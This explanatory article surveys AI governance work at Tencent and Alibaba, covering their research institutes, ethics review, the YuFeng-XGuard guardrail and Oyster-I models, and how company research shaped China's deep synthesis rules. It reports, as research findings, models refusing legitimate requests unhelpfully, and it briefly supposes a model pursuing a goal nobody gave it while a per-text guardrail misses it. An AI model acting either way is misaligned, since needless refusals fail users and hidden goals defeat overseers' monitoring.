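# AI governance research at Tencent and Alibaba, and careers in it

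## What are these institutes, and who does what in each company?

Tencent and Alibaba are two of the largest technology companies in China. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat. Alibaba runs the Taobao and Tmall shopping sites, a large cloud business and the Qwen family of AI models. Both employ researchers who study AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and internal procedures that guide how people build and use AI. The Tencent Research Institute (腾讯研究院, TRI) does this work at Tencent. Alibaba divides it between AliResearch (阿里研究院), which studies policy, and AAIG, a laboratory for AI governance and sustainable development.

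TRI is a policy institute at Tencent that works on law, society and the economy. Its counterpart at Alibaba is AliResearch. Alibaba's AAIG began as a team of algorithm engineers who build systems for catching harmful content and testing AI models. Although AAIG has "governance" in its name, a lawyer who applied there would be applying to an engineering lab.

### The units that touch AI governance

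At least five kinds of unit are involved in AI governance at a company of this size, and Alibaba has all five. These units hire quite different people.

| Kind of unit | What its people do | At Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Policy institute | Study regulation and its effects, write reports, speak to officials and scholars | AliResearch |
| Technical safety lab | Build and test tools that detect harmful content, attacks on models or unfair algorithms | AAIG, at least at its founding |
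| Ethics committee | Set internal rules for research and review projects that carry ethical risk | Science and Technology Ethics Committee |
| Legal and compliance team | Check products against the law, before launch and after it | Staff at group level and in the separate businesses |
| Model team | Train the AI models, which includes training them to refuse dangerous requests | Alibaba Token Hub, which develops Qwen |

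TRI belongs in the first row. Universities and the state already have plenty of people who study regulation, but a company has its own reasons to pay for such a unit. One is access. According to the author note in Porchlight Books' *Caict*, TRI draws on Tencent's "diversified products, enriched practices and huge data asset", which outside scholars mostly cannot see. The other is presumably influence. Officials write rules that bind the company, and the company would like people who know both the subject and its business to take part in the discussions.

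Three state bodies matter most in that conversation. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online content and of AI services offered to the public. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) works on technical standards.

The companies sometimes work as partners with CAICT and CESI. The author note for TRI appears next to one for CAICT's Internet Law Research Center. Alibaba and CESI jointly released a report on the governance of large AI models in December 2024, the third year in a row that Alibaba had published research of this kind, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI* (2024).

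### Tencent Research Institute

The Tencent Research Institute (TRI) lists three research areas on its website: law and policy, digital society, and industrial economy. It has a standing project called AI & Society, alongside others on "tech for good", trends in digital technology and the future of cities. In English posts from April 2020, which give a fair idea of the institute's range, staff wrote about fairness in AI and rules against rogue AI, but also about data competition between companies, an amendment to China's unfair competition law, quantum computing, remote work and the effect of the coronavirus on GDP. Someone who joins TRI to work on AI governance joins a general policy institute, where colleagues may well be working on copyright or the platform economy.

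Tencent has used the name Tencent Research Institute (TRI) twice. The first institute, which opened in 2007, had nothing to do with policy. Zheng Quanzhan, the company's chief architect, headed it, and its purpose was to develop core technology that Tencent's products could use within two to five years. Tencent announced an investment of more than 100 million yuan and six laboratories, for storage technology, data analysis, multimedia, Chinese language processing, distributed networks and wireless technology. The announcement is still easy to find, but it does not describe the origin of today's TRI.

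It is unclear when lawyers and economists took over the name from the engineers, or whether the present institute grew out of the old one. The change had happened by 2019, when Stanford Law School listed the institute's dean as Jason Si (司晓), a doctor of law who had earlier worked at the internet companies NetEase and Xunlei.

Si's other titles are the best evidence of where TRI stands inside Tencent. The Stanford biography lists Si as simultaneously dean of TRI, general manager of Public Strategy Research and Director of Public Policy. In most companies, the person in that last post is responsible for making the company's case to government. An analyst who reached a conclusion that hurt Tencent would therefore have reported it to the person who also ran its public policy. This doesn't make TRI's research wrong, and may make it better informed, but it is a reason to read a TRI report differently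 from a university's.

The formal arrangement may have changed since then. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's more recent profile, *Jason 个人信息*, lists Si as vice president of Tencent and dean of TRI but omits the public policy title. It also describes Si as in charge of Tencent's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology. A vice president who runs policy research is still a company executive first, so the missing title probably makes little practical difference.

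Si also holds many outside positions, including a distinguished research fellowship at the University of Hong Kong, a seat on the council of the China Law Society, and the vice chairmanship of an industry alliance for the industrial internet. Si also supervises doctoral students at Tsinghua University and master's students at Peking University. Posts like these give TRI access to the academic circles that Chinese ministries consult. They also blur the line between company and university work, because the same person may speak sometimes as a scholar and sometimes for Tencent.

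### AliResearch and its AI Governance Center

AliResearch, also called the Alibaba Research Institute, does the same kind of work for Alibaba. Fu Hongyu directs its AI Governance Center and its Data Economy Center. According to a short University of Hong Kong biography, *Fu Hongyu* (2025), Fu is responsible for research on AI governance and data regulation, and has run major projects for the National Social Science Fund, a state research funder. Like Si, Fu holds university posts, as an adjunct associate professor of public administration at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and a researcher at a Tsinghua centre for industrial development and environmental governance.

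Fu is also head researcher of Alibaba's ethics committee, which sets the company's internal rules for AI. Si's biographies list no comparable role. On paper, then, AliResearch explains Alibaba to the outside world, while its leading AI specialist also advises on what the company allows itself to do. It is hard to tell from a biography whether Fu's advisory role has any influence.

The outward-facing role is easier to observe. In September 2025 a delegation of scholars from the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany, Ohio State University, the University of Sheffield and Fudan University visited Alibaba's headquarters in Hangzhou. Fudan University's *IGPP Organizes International Academic Delegation Visit to Alibaba Global Headquarters* (2025) reports that Fu explained the centre's mission and stressed Alibaba's commitment to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and adapt. A colleague,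 Peng Jingzhi, then presented Qwen as a case study. The discussion covered intellectual property, data selection, privacy, access to computing resources and the constraints on AI development in Europe. Fudan's account, which was written by an organiser of the visit, ends by saying that the participants agreed Alibaba's open-source practice leads the world.

Fudan calls Fu's unit the "AI Governance Research Center", a variation on its name that makes it sound like AAIG. A job advertisement or speaker's badge that reads "Alibaba AI governance" could refer to either. The most reliable way to tell them apart is to look for the parent institute's name or check whether the work involves reading regulations or writing code.

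### AAIG, the engineering lab

Alibaba announced AAIG on July 13, 2021. The two news reports from the time both describe it as a laboratory but differ slightly on its size. *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory*, from the technology outlet Synced, reported 120 researchers. *阿裏(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*, from the news feed of the Hong Kong broker uSMART, reported more than a hundred algorithm engineers. The second description is more useful to anyone considering applying.

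The research programme was technical throughout:

- multimodal analysis, which combines evidence from text, images and sound;
- adversarial learning, where engineers attack a model with inputs designed to fool it and then train it to resist;
- causal networks, which try to separate causes from mere correlations;
- multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment;
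- the fairness of algorithms, and ways to explain their decisions.

The lab already had a product, a content-screening service called Green Net (綠網). uSMART reported that it was running in more than 200 settings inside and outside Alibaba and had served over 10,000 business customers. So AAIG was partly a commercial operation from the start, selling a tool other companies needed for their own platforms.

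The lab's stated mission helps explain its misleading name. Alibaba wanted it to build trust in the digital economy, punish behaviour that harms merchants and users, and protect innovation. Much of this is governance *by* AI, which means using software to police a marketplace. The work on fairness and explanation is closer to governance *of* AI, which means scrutinising the software itself. The English phrase "AI governance" usually suggests only the second meaning, so a foreign applicant could easily miss that the lab's mission covered both.

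AAIG's place in Alibaba today is uncertain. The technology ethics chapter of Alibaba's *2026 阿里巴巴環境、社會和治理報告* (2026), its annual environmental, social and governance report, describes the company's current work on AI safety and ethics, including safety tests, screening tools and partnerships with universities. Alibaba credits this work to the company as a whole and does not mention AAIG. The lab may have a new name, its engineers may have moved to other units, or Alibaba may have left out the detail. An applicant should ask which team a post belongs to and who runs it, rather than rely on an organisation chart from 2021.

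The position of the people who train the models has clearly changed. On March 16, 2026, Alibaba announced a new unit, the Alibaba Token Hub, supervised directly by its chief executive, Eddie Wu, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Chairman Joseph Tsai Says AI’s Ultimate Aim Is Broad Social Benefit*. (A token is a small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes.) Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes this group as central to the company's work on foundation models and AI applications.

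This matters for governance because much safety work happens during training. Alibaba lists five stages at which it tries to make a model safe: choosing data sources, filtering the data, labelling it, adjusting the model's preferences so that it recognises risky instructions, and testing the result. A policy researcher at AliResearch can write about these stages, but carrying them out requires engineers with access to the model.

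### The ethics committee

Alibaba set up its ethics committee in 2022. Cheng Li, then chief technology officer, headed it. The committee included seven outside experts in technology, law and philosophy, along with staff from the legal and compliance teams and DAMO Academy, the company's research division. In an interview that Alibaba Cloud republished, Cheng said the committee aimed to become "a gatekeeper for tech innovation". It adopted six principles: AI should be human-centric, inclusive and honest, safe and reliable, protective of privacy, trustworthy and accountable, and open to collaboration.

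The committee's founding concerns were largely about online shopping, as were most of Cheng's examples. Recommendation algorithms that optimise for clicks and sales favour the shops that already sell the most, so Alibaba had built a special section for new products and an algorithm to spot promising goods from small merchants. Cheng also spoke about deepfakes.

Cheng held the post only briefly before Wu Zeming took over as chief technology officer in December 2022 (Dou, 2022, *Alibaba Appoints Its Youngest-Ever CTO in Major Executive Shake-up*). The chief technology officer also chairs the committee, or at least still did in March 2025. Alibaba names neither a chair nor any outside member in the technology ethics chapter of its 2026 report, so it is unclear whether seven independent experts still have seats.

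The system around the committee has grown, though. By March 2026, every Alibaba business had its own standing ethics body, and the group had issued three sets of rules covering ethics governance, ethics review and the safety of AI technology. Reviewers examine AI projects that could endanger human dignity, public order, health or the environment. The procedure depends on the type of technology and the level of risk. They also review open-source releases, including datasets, code and model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves). Alibaba says it reviews these releases because they spread widely and are hard to trace afterwards.

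Alibaba's ethics reviewers may have less power than its security staff. Data security, privacy and cybersecurity report directly to a committee of Alibaba's board, while technology ethics reports one level down, to the Sustainability Steering Committee. Alibaba's *Responsible tech for a sustainable future* describes technology ethics as one of that committee's three working groups, alongside supply chains and diversity. According to the 2026 report, security experts at Alibaba's cloud business can also veto the design of new products. Alibaba mentions no such veto in its account of ethics review.

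## What have they published on AI governance and safety?

AAIG's publications are the easiest to judge because the lab releases its models with its papers, and anyone can download and test them. TRI and Alibaba's policy researchers mostly publish reports and recommendations.

### Tencent Research Institute

In January 2022 TRI released a report on explainable AI, which aims to show why an algorithm reached a decision. TRI's announcement, *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (2022), called it the first such report in China and said it covered the ideas and practice of opening the algorithmic "black box". ChatGPT appeared ten months later, and TRI's next major safety report was about large models.

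The Tencent Research Institute (TRI) wrote the *Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024* with a school at Tsinghua University, a laboratory at Zhejiang University and two Tencent teams, according to ChinAI (2024), political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. One Tencent team builds the company's Hunyuan model and the other, Zhuque, is a security lab, so some of the report's writers work on models themselves.

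Part of the report covers computer security for AI. *Tencent Report* (Anderson, 2024), a short summary on a blockchain news site, describes its advice on protecting a model's source code and development environment. TRI also highlighted the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of ten critical vulnerabilities in language models. When CAICT cited the same list in 2025, ChinAI described this as a sign of how closely Chinese policy researchers follow foreign work.

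The report also covers value alignment, which means getting a model to act in line with human values and intentions. Ding put that topic in the headline of *ChinAI #254*.

Later that year, Tencent took a more commercial view of alignment in *2024大模型十大趋势* (2024), which lists ten trends in large models and had Jason Si on its editorial board. Nine of the trends concern growth and new uses, including bigger computing clusters, emotional companionship and humanoid robots. The tenth is alignment, which Tencent calls an important competitive strength for products and a matter for the future of artificial general intelligence. The commercial argument has some merit, since customers do leave products that embarrass them, but it only gives a company a reason to fix the failures that customers notice.

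TRI's most visible recent work is about jobs. On May 26, 2026, it held a forum called "Living with AI" with the law faculty of the University of Hong Kong, for more than 300 guests. HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026) describes the forum's focus as individual experience, changes in organisations and the reshaping of employment. Si spoke about how AI changes organisations, and Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania about how it affects employment. A final session dealt with medical AI and its ethical limits.

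At the same event, the organisers released *From Super Individuals to Super Teams*, a report on how AI changes organisations. The case studies presented that day included WorkBuddy, a Tencent product, so the forum on AI and work also served as marketing.

The choice of subject fits a wider shift in China towards concern about AI's effect on jobs. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, asked about a dozen influential people in the field to rank seven AI risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, when it was almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other five. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* (2026), Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific" and warns of selection bias.

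The surveys and the forum suggest the same change, but that doesn't show that either caused the other. Sheehan attributes the change partly to a public outcry over driverless taxis in Wuhan in 2024 and partly to a weak job market, neither of which TRI caused. The surveys and the forum also may not be fully independent evidence. Sheehan describes the survey respondents as people who inform government regulation and company policy, which also fairly describes TRI's staff.

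### Alibaba's policy papers

Alibaba's fullest statement on international governance is a 2024 consultation draft, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and China's Approach"). Gu Dengchen and Liu Ming of Alibaba wrote it with Sheng Shuyang and Wang Jingyu of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Gu earlier published a study of American AI governance through AliResearch.

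Gu and colleagues' central idea is "governance for development". They argue that generative AI is still an immature product, useful mainly for office work with text, and that nobody yet understands its risks well. In their view, governments that treat possible risks as actual ones will regulate too early and hold the industry back. They conclude that failing to develop is the greatest risk. On safety, they want flexible rules, common standards that let national systems work together, and a UN scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change.

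Several of these positions suit Alibaba. The draft calls for non-discriminatory market access and the free movement of talent, capital and technology, and it credits large cloud companies, including Alibaba's, with making AI cheaper. It also says that only those who develop and use the technology on the front line can directly perceive its risks. The draft offers some evidence for this, citing Stanford figures that show industry released 108 new foundation models in 2023 and universities 28. But the same figures would support giving outside researchers more computing power and better access to companies' models, so that they depend less on what companies choose to tell them.

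The draft divides a model's life into four stages: training, launch, generation of content and dissemination of content. Alibaba's report with CESI gives a better idea of what happens at each. Qian Lei, an Alibaba vice president, introduced it in December 2024 as a two-part approach, with safety built into the model and then protective screening around it, as Wallstreetcn reported. The safety chapter followed in April 2025. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, summarised it in its newsletter AI Safety in China:

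- **Training.** Alibaba adjusts its models with datasets tailored to Chinese regulations and culture. Annotators follow detailed rulebooks, and the company logs their work.
- **Launch.** Internal teams attack the model before release to find its weaknesses, partly with automated tools.
- **Generation.** For common questions, the system can return an answer that Alibaba has approved in advance. Otherwise it screens both the question and the model's reply.
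- **Dissemination.** Users can report harmful content, and people oversee the automated detection.

Concordia called this rare transparency from a major Chinese developer. It also found that many of the techniques match those of Western companies but are mostly used to comply with Chinese rules. The pre-approved answers, for example, are a sensible way to avoid dangerous mistakes on medical questions, but they work equally well for keeping a chatbot to acceptable answers on political ones.

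Alibaba's *Model Governance* page now also sets rules for people who use its models. It bans uses of Qwen such as fraud, the exploitation of minors and surveillance without consent, and requires a qualified person to review high-stakes medical, legal and financial outputs. Alibaba says it may limit or suspend accounts that break the rules, but the rules are harder to enforce once someone has downloaded an open model and runs it on their own computers. The CESI report had suggested that licences for open-source AI might need stricter limits on use than those for ordinary open-source software.

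### How AAIG's guardrail model works

A guardrail model is a separate model that reads a user's request or an AI's answer and rates how risky it is. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents AAIG's guardrail model, so the lab was still using that name in January 2026. The full version has 8 billion parameters, or weights, and the small one has 0.6 billion. Both are built on Qwen3.

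The process has five steps:

1. The operator gives the model a text, along with a list of short codes. One code means "safe" and 28 others stand for kinds of risk, such as "dw" for dangerous weapons and "med" for unqualified medical advice.
2. The first token the model writes is one of these codes.
3. The model has also calculated a probability for every code on the list. The probability of the code it chose becomes the confidence score.
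4. The operator's software compares the score with a threshold for that risk category. If the score is at or above the threshold, the text counts as unsafe.
5. If someone needs a reason, the model goes on to write a short explanation. Otherwise it stops after one token, which saves time.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and the guardrail labels the question "med" with a score of 0.62. A shopping assistant with a threshold of 0.5 for that category would block the question, while a health information service with a threshold of 0.8 would allow it. The score is the same in both cases, but each operator sets its own threshold.

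The score measures the model's confidence in the category, not how harmful the text is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a text gets 0.45 for "malicious code", 0.44 for "hacker attack" and 0.11 for "safe". The two unsafe categories add up to 0.89, but the rule uses only the highest score, so the text passes if the threshold is 0.5. An operator can set lower thresholds for categories that overlap.

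Lin and colleagues say that the explanations expose the model's reasoning, but the model writes them after choosing the code, so they are closer to a justification than to a record of how it decided. When the team made an early version explain first and classify afterwards, its accuracy on AI answers fell from 80.6 to 78.3. Further training with rewards for correct labels closed that gap, but the team left this training out of the final model because it did little to improve quick decisions.

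Operators can also change the rules in plain language without retraining the full-size model. In one demonstration, an online shop adds a prohibited-goods category that covers hunting tools. Someone then asks for marketing points for a mousetrap that can also catch weasels, and the model flags the request with a score of 0.67. The model did well on AAIG's test of such new shopping rules. It did worse when operators widened or narrowed an existing category, and about a third of the texts it flagged in those cases were false alarms.

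Lin and colleagues compared their model with other open guardrails using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100. These are the averages for the full-size model.

| What the models had to judge | YuFeng-XGuard | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 82.8 | 79.4 (PolyGuard) |
| AI answers | 85.7 | 83.6 (Qwen3Guard) |
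| Requests in many languages | 83.9 | 85.7 (Qwen3Guard) |
| AI answers in many languages | 83.8 | 82.6 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Requests designed to evade safeguards | 97.6 | 94.2 (PolyGuard) |
| Answers to risky questions, including safe and helpful ones | 80.8 | 75.5 (GPT-OSS-SafeGuard) |

YuFeng-XGuard's lead on users' requests comes almost entirely from one benchmark, which tests whether a guardrail wrongly blocks harmless text. YuFeng-XGuard scored 41.9 on it, and PolyGuard scored 10.3. The advantage matters because false alarms make people switch guardrails off, though 41.9 is still a poor score.

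YuFeng-XGuard's lead on AI answers is less convincing because it depends on S-Eval, a benchmark that several of the same researchers helped create and that also supplied much of the model's training data. On the other six benchmarks, YuFeng-XGuard averages 84.9 and Qwen3Guard, in its more lenient setting, averages 85.9. The last row of the table also uses a version of S-Eval. Qwen3Guard comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so two units of the company have built guardrails of about the same quality.

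### Oyster-I and "constructive" safety

AAIG's other main project is about how a model should answer risky questions, whereas a guardrail can only block a text or let it pass. Duan, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) base *Oyster-I* on the observation that many of these questions come from people who are distressed, confused or misinformed. A flat refusal doesn't help them and may send them to a less careful source.

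Their alternative, constructive safety alignment, trains a model to find the legitimate need behind a request and meet it safely. In one of their examples, a student wants a pirated copy of Photoshop because a thesis is due within 48 hours. A refusal is safe but scores only 0.2 out of 1 for satisfaction. A better answer would acknowledge the deadline and suggest free or legal software.

To produce training data, the team has a model write down its strategies for an answer, such as "keep an empathetic tone". An evaluator checks the answer for safety, and the model may revise any strategy. A second evaluator then checks how satisfied the user would be, and the model may revise only the strategies that concern helpfulness, leaving the safety strategies unchanged. The first round often turns a harmful answer into a bare refusal, and the second turns the refusal into a useful answer. The team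 then trains the final model to prefer the better versions.

Duan and colleagues tested the result on 383 questions in Chinese: 101 harmless, 182 risky but well meant, and 100 hostile. Trained raters judged whether each answer was safe. They also imagined themselves as the user and rated how willing they would be to use the system again. The constructive score is that willingness minus twice the share of unsafe answers. These are the human ratings:

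| Model | Safe answers | Willingness to return | Constructive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, the starting model | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Oyster-I | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| o1 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Oyster-I's tie with GPT-5 is impressive because Oyster-I is far smaller than the commercial systems of the time. But the tie depends on the number two in the formula, which sets the penalty for unsafe answers. Oyster-I wins with a heavier penalty, and GPT-5 wins with a lighter one. GPT-5 led by 0.61 to 0.56 when an AI judge replaced the human raters.

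The training also lowered Oyster-I's score on a test of common sense by about ten points, although its average score on mathematics and programming rose.

The more serious doubt is whether willingness to return is the right measure. A consumer app would choose it, but a person in crisis might happily return to a chatbot that does them no good. One test question comes from someone who appears to be considering an overdose. A one-line refusal scored zero, while Oyster-I got full marks for expressing sympathy, correcting a false belief about what would happen, and giving a crisis line and other sources of help. Oyster-I's answer does look like the best one. However, the raters were safety experts playing a role, and most tests ended after one exchange. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has too few cases of self-harm and emotional vulnerability, the cases that motivated the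 method.

### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

Harmful content and ordinary crime are the best-covered risks in this work. YuFeng-XGuard's 28 categories include fraud, hacking, harassment, privacy, extremism and several kinds of harm to children. The largest groups in Oyster-I's benchmark are cybersecurity violations, terrorism, sexual content, general crime and gambling.

Weapons that could kill very large numbers of people get much less attention. AAIG's description of "dangerous weapons" mentions firearms and explosives, and its category for scientific ethics mentions irresponsible genetic engineering. An operator could add a category for biological or chemical weapons, but the standard list has none. Alibaba's rules for Qwen forbid promoting terrorism and interfering with power grids but don't name these weapons either.

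These tools do little to address loss of control. A guardrail checks one text at a time, so it could easily miss a model that writes harmless sentences while working towards a goal nobody gave it. Duan and colleagues list the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, as future work.

The Alibaba–Tsinghua draft contains the most serious discussion of the subject. Gu and colleagues call preventing loss of control and misuse the core international issue in advanced AI. They worry that if models people do not fully understand are connected to cars and robots, the consequences could be catastrophic and impossible to trace. They single out military applications and terrorism as forms of misuse. They also mention proposals for "red lines", such as a system beginning to deceive people, but they leave the content and enforcement of those lines to future research and give no criteria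 for when a company should stop training a model.

The CESI report, which is much closer to Alibaba's daily practice, does not discuss catastrophic risks, according to Concordia. That may reflect what Chinese policy circles worry about. Catastrophic risk was an option in Sheehan's surveys, and in 2026 it ranked far behind misinformation and jobs.

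## How far does their work shape Chinese rules and company conduct?

TRI almost certainly changed the wording of one national regulation on AI. It is much harder to show that any of these institutes has made a Chinese rule more lenient or changed how Tencent or Alibaba builds its models.

### How China makes an AI rule

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) found that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies mostly shaped the two regulations he studied, while Xi Jinping and other leaders gave only general direction. He traced the key terms in the finished regulations back through state media and policy papers, and spoke to people who had advised on the drafting.

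Sheehan calls the process a "policy funnel" and divides it into four layers:

1. **Real-world events.** A new app or a public scandal creates a demand for rules.
2. **Ideology.** Xi's views and party doctrine affect how officials understand the problem.
3. **The "world of ideas".** Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies propose solutions and argue about them.
4. **The bureaucracy.** Party and government bodies, so far mainly the CAC, write the rules.

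Proposals often move back and forth between these layers. A company institute works mostly in the world of ideas, but it may get another chance to influence a rule during drafting, because the CAC has limited expertise in the technical and legal details of AI. Officials may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation. Some offer general comments, some write commissioned reports, and a few draft passages themselves. The CAC bureau in charge then circulates the text to other bureaus and ministries, publishes a draft for public comment, and consults the ministries again before it issues the final version.

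A company can comment on the published draft like anyone else. But officials have chosen the subject and vocabulary by then, so a company that wants to change either has to get involved earlier.

### The deep synthesis rules

Deepfakes became a public issue in China in February 2019, when an internet user posted a clip from an old television drama with one actress's face swapped for another's. A face-swapping app called Zao caused a second outcry that August. In November the CAC and two other state bodies banned the use of deep learning to create fake news and required conspicuous labels on false audio and video made with it.

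Tencent had reason to worry about what would come next, because it owns streaming platforms, a film studio and online games, all of which could use AI-generated media. In May 2020 TRI published a report whose title included "Deep Synthesis's First Year of Commercialization". TRI argued that it was "amateur and unscientific" to call all AI-generated content "deepfakes", and proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) as a neutral term. The report described uses in entertainment, education and health care, discussed fraud, misinformation and election interference, and reviewed American and European proposals for regulation. But TRI predicted that the technology "won't erode truth in society" and urged governments not to rush.

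According to Sheehan, the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the Tencent Research Institute's report. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee still used "deepfakes" when it listed internet problems that needed new law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft regulation on deep synthesis on January 28, 2022. The CAC and two ministries signed the final version that November, and it took effect in January 2023.

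Nobody outside the drafting process knows how the term got from TRI to the CAC. Sheehan wrote in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that Tencent had "managed to introduce and popularize" it. The 2024 study says more cautiously that Tencent's government relations staff may have pushed for the term, or the drafters may have picked up a phrase already in circulation. Either way, the phrase came from TRI, and Tencent is the only company Sheehan credits with it.

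| What TRI argued in 2020 | What the CAC did in 2022 |
|---|---|
| "Deepfake" is the wrong name for AI-generated media in general | Used "deep synthesis" and left "deepfake" out of the regulation |
| The field includes many useful applications besides face swaps | Adopted a broad definition covering text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes |
| Governments should be tolerant and avoid hasty regulation | Imposed binding duties on companies offering any of these |

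Providers must review users' prompts and the output, watermark everything they generate or edit, and add a visible label where the content might mislead the public. Users must register under their real names. If someone wants to edit another person's face or voice, the provider must remind them to get consent. Some providers must also assess the security of their service and file details with the algorithm registry, a government database.

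So Tencent got the vocabulary it wanted but not the obligations, which went well beyond the labels required in 2019. TRI's report may even have hurt the company. To show how useful the technology was, TRI described a field much larger than face swapping, and the CAC then regulated that larger field. Sheehan offers this only as a possibility, since officials may have planned a broad rule anyway. The regulation may also be somewhat milder than one aimed specifically at deepfakes, but there is no way to know what the CAC would have written without TRI.

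In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into how the algorithms of two food delivery companies, Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me, pushed riders to run red lights. Within a year the CAC had drafted a rule requiring such companies to protect workers' pay and rest. Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the requirement was added because of the article and the public anger it caused. Journalists, building on the work of sociologists, had therefore added an obligation that the companies are very unlikely to have requested, and there is better evidence for their influence than for TRI's.

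### Committees, standards and expert groups

Companies also influence rules through technical work, which is less visible than their reports. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance, which CAICT leads in practice, to set up a committee on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the detection of illegal content. The committee held workshops with academics, think tanks and leading internet companies, and drafted standards, certification schemes and a self-discipline pledge. In January 2020, four months before TRI's report appeared, it asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes and to send recommendations. This gave companies a direct way to advise the people doing preparatory work for regulation.

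Standards matter because they set measurable thresholds for vague duties. In October 2023 a Chinese standards body published a draft with tests that a generative AI model would have to pass before its developer could register it. Less than 4 percent of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 percent of the model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. Regulators were already withholding registration until they were satisfied with a model's safety, so these thresholds could decide whether a product launched.

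A company probably gains more from a sensible way of measuring that 90 percent than from a more favorable name for the technology. But arguing about measurement requires people who have tested models, who are more likely to work at AAIG or on a model team than at TRI or AliResearch. Alibaba's joint report with CESI is a partial exception, because it presented the company's safety procedures to a state body that works on standards, though it is unclear whether any of those procedures became part of a standard.

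Expert groups are even harder to trace. The CAC sometimes forms one to draft a regulation but does not always publish its membership, though some scholars advertise their role. Jason Si and Fu Hongyu both hold university posts that would make them plausible members, but it is unclear whether either has served in one.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, names contributors from both companies. The conference is an organisation that holds a large annual meeting on internet policy in China. The report lists three people from Tencent (Wang Mengyin, Wang Rong and Xu Deliang) and others from Alibaba Cloud, a business unit separate from AliResearch. It gives no job titles or departments, so it does not show whether any of the Tencent contributors work at TRI.

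BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) says that Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei "took part in drafting" the report, which probably overstates their role. The list of contributors includes anyone who supplied content or comments. The eleven members of the writing group came from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference, and none came from a company. The report also carries a notice that it does not represent any institution's position, so a name on the list does not commit Tencent or Alibaba to anything.

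The conference report's recommendations are firmer than those in Alibaba's own policy work. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. The draft that Alibaba wrote with Tsinghua in 2024 left such thresholds to future research. Both documents describe the most serious risks as poorly understood, which is a reason to wait in the Alibaba draft and a reason to prepare in the conference report. It is unclear which position the company contributors took.

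### Lobbying or expertise?

This research can easily be read as lobbying in academic form. Sheehan describes TRI's deep synthesis report as convenient for Tencent and as an attempt to steer the debate away from the threat of deepfakes. TRI's dean has also served as Tencent's director of public policy. Even if such a report is entirely accurate, a company can choose which subjects its researchers study and which results they publish.

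But regulators need technical knowledge that companies have. The CAC's experience is in controlling online content. At one meeting, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported and Sheehan cites, officials understood so little about algorithms that ByteDance's representatives had to use metaphors and simple language. Such ignorance produces bad rules. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring both the training data and the output of generative AI to be "true and accurate", a standard that perhaps no chatbot could meet. The version it issued that July, after intense debate, was much less restrictive.

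This is a good argument for asking companies how their systems work, but a much weaker one for asking them how strict the law should be. TRI's report addressed both questions. Its point about terminology was sound, and Sheehan agrees that "deep synthesis" was the more appropriate term for AI-generated content. Its prediction that the technology was no threat to truth in society was a political judgement that Tencent had no special qualification to make. The CAC used TRI's term and a similarly broad definition, but still regulated the technology. That seems about the right weight to give a company's think tank, whether or not officials reasoned this way.

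Regulators also have other sources of information. The CAC's algorithm registry requires companies to list the datasets they used for training and to submit a security assessment, most of which the CAC keeps private. The CAC can also ask CAICT, which has much better access than any company institute. CAICT's parent ministry co-signed both of the regulations that Sheehan studied. CAICT led the committee that the CAC had requested, and it helps to certify companies' AI systems. It also decides who gets invited to the workshops that Tencent and Alibaba can attend.

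Sheehan's 2023 paper singles out CAICT and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance among the think tanks and scholars who contribute to rulemaking, but does not list a company institute with them. Academics can advise the CAC without representing a firm it regulates, which helps explain why Alibaba and TRI have both written reports with Tsinghua.

A company's access also depends on politics. From 2015 to 2019 the CAC left much to self-regulation, but between 2020 and 2022 it intervened more and was at times uncompromising. After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, gave a defiant speech in late 2020, the planned stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group was cancelled, and good relations with the officials who draft rules on algorithms would not have done much to prevent it.

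### Does the research bind the companies?

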